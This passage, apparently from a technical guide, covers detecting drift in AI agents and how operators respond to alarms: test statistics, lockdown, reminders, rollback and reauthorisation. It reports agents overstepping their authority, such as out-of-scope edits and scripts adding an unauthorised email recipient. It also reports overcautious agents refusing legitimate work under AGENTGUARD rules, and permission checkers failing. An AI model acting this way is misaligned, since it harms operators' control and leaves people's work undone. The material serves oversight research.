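The guard caught one of four drifts before harm. One of the two faithful runs had a false alarm. Overall, the guard raised two false alarms in 1,297 drift-free steps (169 each for A, B and C, 90 for D, 400 for E and 300 for F), or about 1.5 per 1,000 steps.

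Run D shows why accuracy per run is misleading. The agent drifted and the guard raised an alarm, so the run would count as a success, even though the alarm came 80 steps before the drift.

Short test runs can hide a false alarm problem that appears in long ones. Suppose a guard detects every drift at once but also has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each faithful step, and half the runs contain drift. In runs of 8 steps, only 4% of faithful runs have a false alarm, and accuracy is 98%. In runs of 400 steps, 87% of faithful runs have one, and accuracy falls to 57%. Even 57% overstates the guard's performance, because it counts a drifting run as a detection even if the alarm came before the drift. If drift starts at step 200, that happens in 63% of drifting runs. Unlike accuracy, the false alarm rate is the same at both run lengths, at 5 per 1,000 faithful steps.

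A single combined score can hide such differences too. Iovine and colleagues compute one by multiplying the share of drifts detected, the share of alarms that are not false, and one minus the delay as a fraction of the permitted delay. A detector with values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.32. A detector with values of 0.4, 1 and 0.8 gets the same score, although it misses 60% of drifts.

### How many runs the test needs

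The number of faithful runs limits how low a false-alarm rate the test can establish. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the calculation for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. If the true rate is π, the chance of no false alarm in n independent runs is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

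(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Faithful runs, none with a false alarm | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Showing a false-alarm rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 faithful runs without a single false alarm. If one occurs, the operator needs 473 runs to support the same claim, and should plan for this before testing instead of adding runs until the result looks good. A guard with a true rate of 0.5% would probably fail the smaller test, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 runs without a false alarm.

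The formula assumes the runs are independent. The 100 inbox sessions in *Lost in Context Compaction* combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of the same message, so they carry less information than 100 unrelated tasks. The limit also applies only to runs of the length tested. If false alarms occur at a constant rate per step, a 1% chance of a false alarm in a 400-step run becomes about 10% in a 4,000-step run.

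The number of drifting runs determines how precisely the test can estimate the detection rate. If the guard catches 24 of 30 drifts, the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. The operator needs enough runs for each kind of drift, since a guard may catch drift from lost rules but miss drift from ambiguous subtasks. Setting the thresholds takes several hundred more faithful runs, which the operator cannot reuse in the test.

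### Signs of a bad test

Some faults are visible in a published report before anyone repeats the experiment:

- The synthetic drift has an abrupt edge. If a rule that looks at one step at a time catches as many drifts as a detector with a memory, the test probably contains little gradual drift.
- The drift always starts at the same step. In the main simulations of *From Admission to Invariants*, it starts at step 50, so a guard that raised an alarm at step 51 of every run would have a perfect detection rate.
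- The "agent" is a random generator. The same paper's test on an agent framework used a program that picked tools according to preset probabilities, which can test the statistics but not how language models drift.
- Someone chose the thresholds on the test runs. Suppose 20 settings each have a true false-alarm rate of 5% per run. If their errors were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them had no false alarms in 40 runs, and a report that gave only that setting would make it look flawless.
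- The average delay leaves out missed drifts. A detector that catches only the most obvious cases will then look fast.

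## Deciding what the guard does after a drift alarm

An alarm does not correct an agent, so the operator has to decide beforehand what happens next. A tighten-only guard responds by removing permissions. The software around it can also remind the agent of its task, restore an earlier state, start a fresh run or ask a person to reauthorise the work. Suppose an alarm comes at step 200 of the finance run, 30 steps after the agent's first write to the database:

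| Response | What it repairs | What it leaves in place | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove permissions for the rest of the run | Nothing, but it prevents further harm through the lost tools | The mistaken goal and the edits already made | The agent may be unable to finish |
| Remind the agent of its task | A missing or neglected instruction | The edits already made | A short message, and sometimes a derailed agent |
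| Restore an earlier state | Recent changes, if the saved state includes the database | Any cause older than the saved state | All good work since that state |
| Start a fresh run | A misleading history | Changes outside the run | Most of the progress so far |
| Ask a person to reauthorise | Doubt about what the agent may do | The edits already made | A delay and some of that person's attention |

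### Lockdown and honest mistakes

Permanent tightening suits an attack because the planted text stays in the agent's context and could lead the agent to misuse any permission the guard restores. The finance agent, however, drifted because its summary lost the rule about source data. Removing write access to the database stops the edits, but the summary still describes them as part of the task. The agent may try to make the same edits through the report's refresh job, or use up its remaining steps repeating a blocked call.

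Retry loops can use up all of a run's steps. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested small models trained to resist planted instructions. One ran out of steps on 99% of harmless tasks, compared with 49.5% for the original model. The model itself was refusing or failing to act, so this result only suggests what a guard's refusals might do.

The best argument for restrictions is that they contain an agent even when nobody knows it has begun to drift. In the finance run, the agent lost email and web access early, which protected the customer records throughout. A drift detector would not have protected them before its alarm, or at all if it missed the drift. As Silverlock says of the Cloudflare example, "Nothing here relied on the model behaving." This is a strong argument for narrow permissions from the start, but a weaker one for permanent lockdown after a drift alarm, because by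 then the operator knows something may be wrong and can try to correct it.

Silverlock concedes that a broad policy will deny benign activity along with malicious activity, especially while data labels are coarse. Those denials serve as evidence when someone reviews the permissions for future tasks, but the current task does not regain any permissions.

An operator who counts only breaches won't see how many tasks go unfinished. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Llama-4-Maverick drifted least but also had the lowest share of runs completed without a breach, at 25%. Ministral-3-14B drifted in 24% of runs but had the highest share, at 63%. Restrictions can move an agent towards Llama-4-Maverick's result, with less drift but fewer finished tasks, so the operator should compare responses to an alarm by how many runs finish the task within its limits.

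### What a reminder can repair

The most thoroughly tested reminder corrects an agent's manner rather than its work. Ding and colleagues inserted one scripted exchange of about 78 tokens into long coding sessions. They used it to tell the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and to show that a request for a command should get only the command in reply. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. With Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was still present about 100 messages later.

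They also inserted exchanges of the same shape with unrelated content. These are the average scores for Sonnet 5, where 3 is fully assistant-like:

| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same instruction given twice, without the demonstration | 2.99 |
| The scripted exchange | 2.91 |
| Unrelated exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Unrelated exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
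| Unrelated exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

The unrelated exchanges produced between a quarter and almost half of the scripted exchange's gain, which suggests that any short, orderly exchange partly resets a model's style. The reminder's wording probably explains much of the rest, since it includes a denial of having preferences and several test questions are about preferences. The scripted exchange also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted.

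Restating the session's original goal word for word was much less effective, and its effect faded as the score moved back towards its level with no insertion. The scores measure the model's manner, so this result doesn't show that such a reminder fails to bring an agent back to its task. A model can return to its task while still naming a favourite programming language.

Evidence about tasks is more encouraging. In *The Missing Boundary*, restoring the lost limits stopped the unauthorised actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 ordinary maintenance tasks each. With the original requests, Claude Code made changes outside the permitted scope in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. The researchers then added a sentence to each request naming the permitted environment,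 owner and component, and none of the agents attempted an out-of-scope action in the 384 reruns. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

These agents had the sentence from the start, whereas a reminder after an alarm reaches an agent with a long history of doing the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues also took the sentences from the answer key, so no rule was missing. Their result still suggests that a reminder should state the task's limits instead of only repeating the goal. For example, "edit only the report and leave the source data unchanged" tells the finance agent which of its current edits are wrong, which "tidy the quarterly report" does not.

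Reminders can also make an agent refuse proper work. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, turned records of 461 failed coding runs into 15 rules, each with a condition, a prohibited action and a safer alternative. Their system adds the relevant rules to the agent's context before it acts, and removes no permissions. They ran 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without:

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
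|---|---|---|
| Run fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Some improper action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| All harmless work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |

The fall in completed harmless work could be due to chance, but the rise in refusals is too large for that. Full success rose anyway because it also required the agent to handle a trap correctly, which it did in 62.7% of runs with the rules and 25.0% without. Every task contained a trap, either an unsafe request, a missing file or command, or an ambiguous instruction. On ordinary tasks without one, the rules would help less and carry the same risk of refusals.

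### Interrupting, rolling back and starting again

An accurate alarm doesn't guarantee that interrupting the agent will help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when an agent would fail, with an AUC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required several lookups, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while another's hardly changed.

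To decide whether a response is worthwhile, they use three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without it, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive when p > d / (r + d).

In a 50-task pilot with simulated household chores, the agent failed 89% of tasks without the response (p). The response rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and broke about 56% of the runs that would have succeeded (d). With these rates, the response helps if p is above d / (r + d) = 0.56 / 0.68 = 82%, so it should have helped here. In the full test, one version raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. With the same r and d, the response would have lowered the success rate of an agent that failed only half its tasks by 22 percentage points.

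Drift is probably much rarer than that, so the rule is hard to meet. If 2% of runs drift and the response rescues 60% of them, it must ruin no more than about 1.2% of faithful runs. Both false alarms that lead to a lockdown and reminders that confuse the agent count towards that limit.

The agents in these tests had at most 15 actions and were failing at their tasks rather than drifting from them. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer, so an alarm at step 200 may do less harm. But rolling back discards more work when the saved state is old, and the operator rarely knows exactly when gradual drift began. In the finance run, returning to step 165 would remove the edits if the saved state included the database, but the agent would still have the faulty summary from step 150.

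A fresh run removes that summary. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even perfectly chosen interruptions would gain only 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and keeping the better result would gain 7 to 11. An operator can choose the better of two reports, but this method doesn't work when two agents are changing the same live database.

Fresh runs can go wrong too. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report of October 2026 about an agent whose context was reset during a task. The agent then took up an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, but never ran them. Zava recommends that the surrounding system reload the task and its permitted scope before the agent may use a tool again, and that operators force a reset in a test environment to see what the agent does next.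 One incident doesn't show how often agents go wrong after a reset, but these precautions take little effort.

The operator also has to choose what to carry over from the old run to the new one. Notes from the old run can transfer the drift, as they did for some of Vaid's cheating agents. The original request and a checked list of finished work are safer to carry over. In Silverlock's design, protected data passed to a new task keeps its classification unless someone with authority lowers it, so a restart does not bypass the restriction.

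### Reauthorising when one task becomes another

A person could also decide before the drift gets far. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, proposes that an agent be reauthorised from outside at every material change of task, because it can keep a legitimate goal and still invent workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. The surrounding system would decide whether the new action is allowed, rather than leaving that to an agent trying to finish. In the finance run, that decision would come at step 170, when the work moves from the report to the database.

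The proposal depends on a person or system recognising the change. A declared scope makes that easy at step 170, but it is much harder when an agent gradually moves from small rounding corrections to large ones within the same report. Soto separates failures in task lineage (how the current work descends from the authorised task) from failures to identify its scope, and argues that they need different controls.

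Leaving the decision to another model works badly if that model hasn't been told what the agent is allowed to do. Yang and colleagues tested the automatic checkers in three products, which approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 10% to 37% of authorised ones. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. With those rules added, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 2% to 3% of authorised ones.

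Some of the remaining errors came from how the checkers weighed risk. In one test, the Codex checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually because they seemed small or reversible. This rule is wrong for gradual drift, where every step is small, so a missing authorisation should be enough to block an action.

A person who gets too many requests may stop reading them. Silverlock compares constant approvals to Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that users clicked through it. Asking when the task changes would produce fewer requests than asking at every step. If the person agrees that the database needs fixing, a strict tighten-only guard requires a new task with permission to fix it. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* describes a suitable arrangement, in which an agent gets access to specific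 actions only when it needs them and holds no permanent permissions. Pausing the run for an answer doesn't break the tighten-only rule, because the agent takes no steps while it waits and regains no permissions afterwards.

### One decision with invented costs

Suppose the operator has two options for the alarm at step 200. With immediate lockdown, the guard removes all write access for the rest of the run. With a reminder first, the software restates the manager's rule and resets the detector's running sum, and the guard removes write access only after a second alarm. All the figures below are invented:

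- After a lockdown, someone has to finish the report by hand, which costs $200.
- A reminder costs $2 and returns a drifting agent to its task in 60% of cases.
- If the reminder fails, the agent makes 24 more unwanted edits before the second alarm. Each costs $12.50 to repair, or $300 in total.
- In 5% of cases, a faithful agent loses its way after the reminder or triggers a second false alarm, and someone has to finish its report for $200.

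Damage from before the alarm is the same either way, so it can be left out. Lockdown costs $200 whether or not the agent has drifted. If q is the probability that the alarm is genuine, the average cost of a reminder first is

2 + q × 0.40 × (300 + 200) + (1 − q) × 0.05 × 200.

With q at 0.5, this is 2 + 100 + 5 = $107, about half the cost of lockdown. The next table varies q and the harm that a drifting agent does between the two alarms:

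| Chance that the alarm is genuine | Reminder first, $300 of harm | Reminder first, $1,000 of harm | Reminder first, $10,000 of harm | Immediate lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $31 | $59 | $419 | $200 |
| 50% | $107 | $247 | $2,047 | $200 |
| 90% | $183 | $435 | $3,675 | $200 |

It is better to try a reminder first when a few more edits would be easy to repair, or when the alarm is probably false and the possible harm is moderate. Immediate lockdown is better when the next few steps could do serious damage.

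With $300 of harm and an even chance that the alarm is genuine, the reminder has to work in only 23% of drifting runs to beat lockdown, well below the assumed 60%. An operator can measure the real rate by copying each drifting test run when the alarm goes off and continuing each copy under a different response. The operator also needs to do this with faithful runs that set off false alarms, to measure how often a reminder does damage.

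The operator can also combine the two responses. At the first alarm, the guard could permanently remove the tools for merging customers and dropping columns, while the software sends the reminder and leaves ordinary edits available. Suppose this reduces the possible harm from $10,000 to $300, and 10% of tasks need the lost tools. With an even chance that the alarm is genuine, the average cost is at most $127, compared with $200 for full lockdown and $2,047 for the reminder alone.
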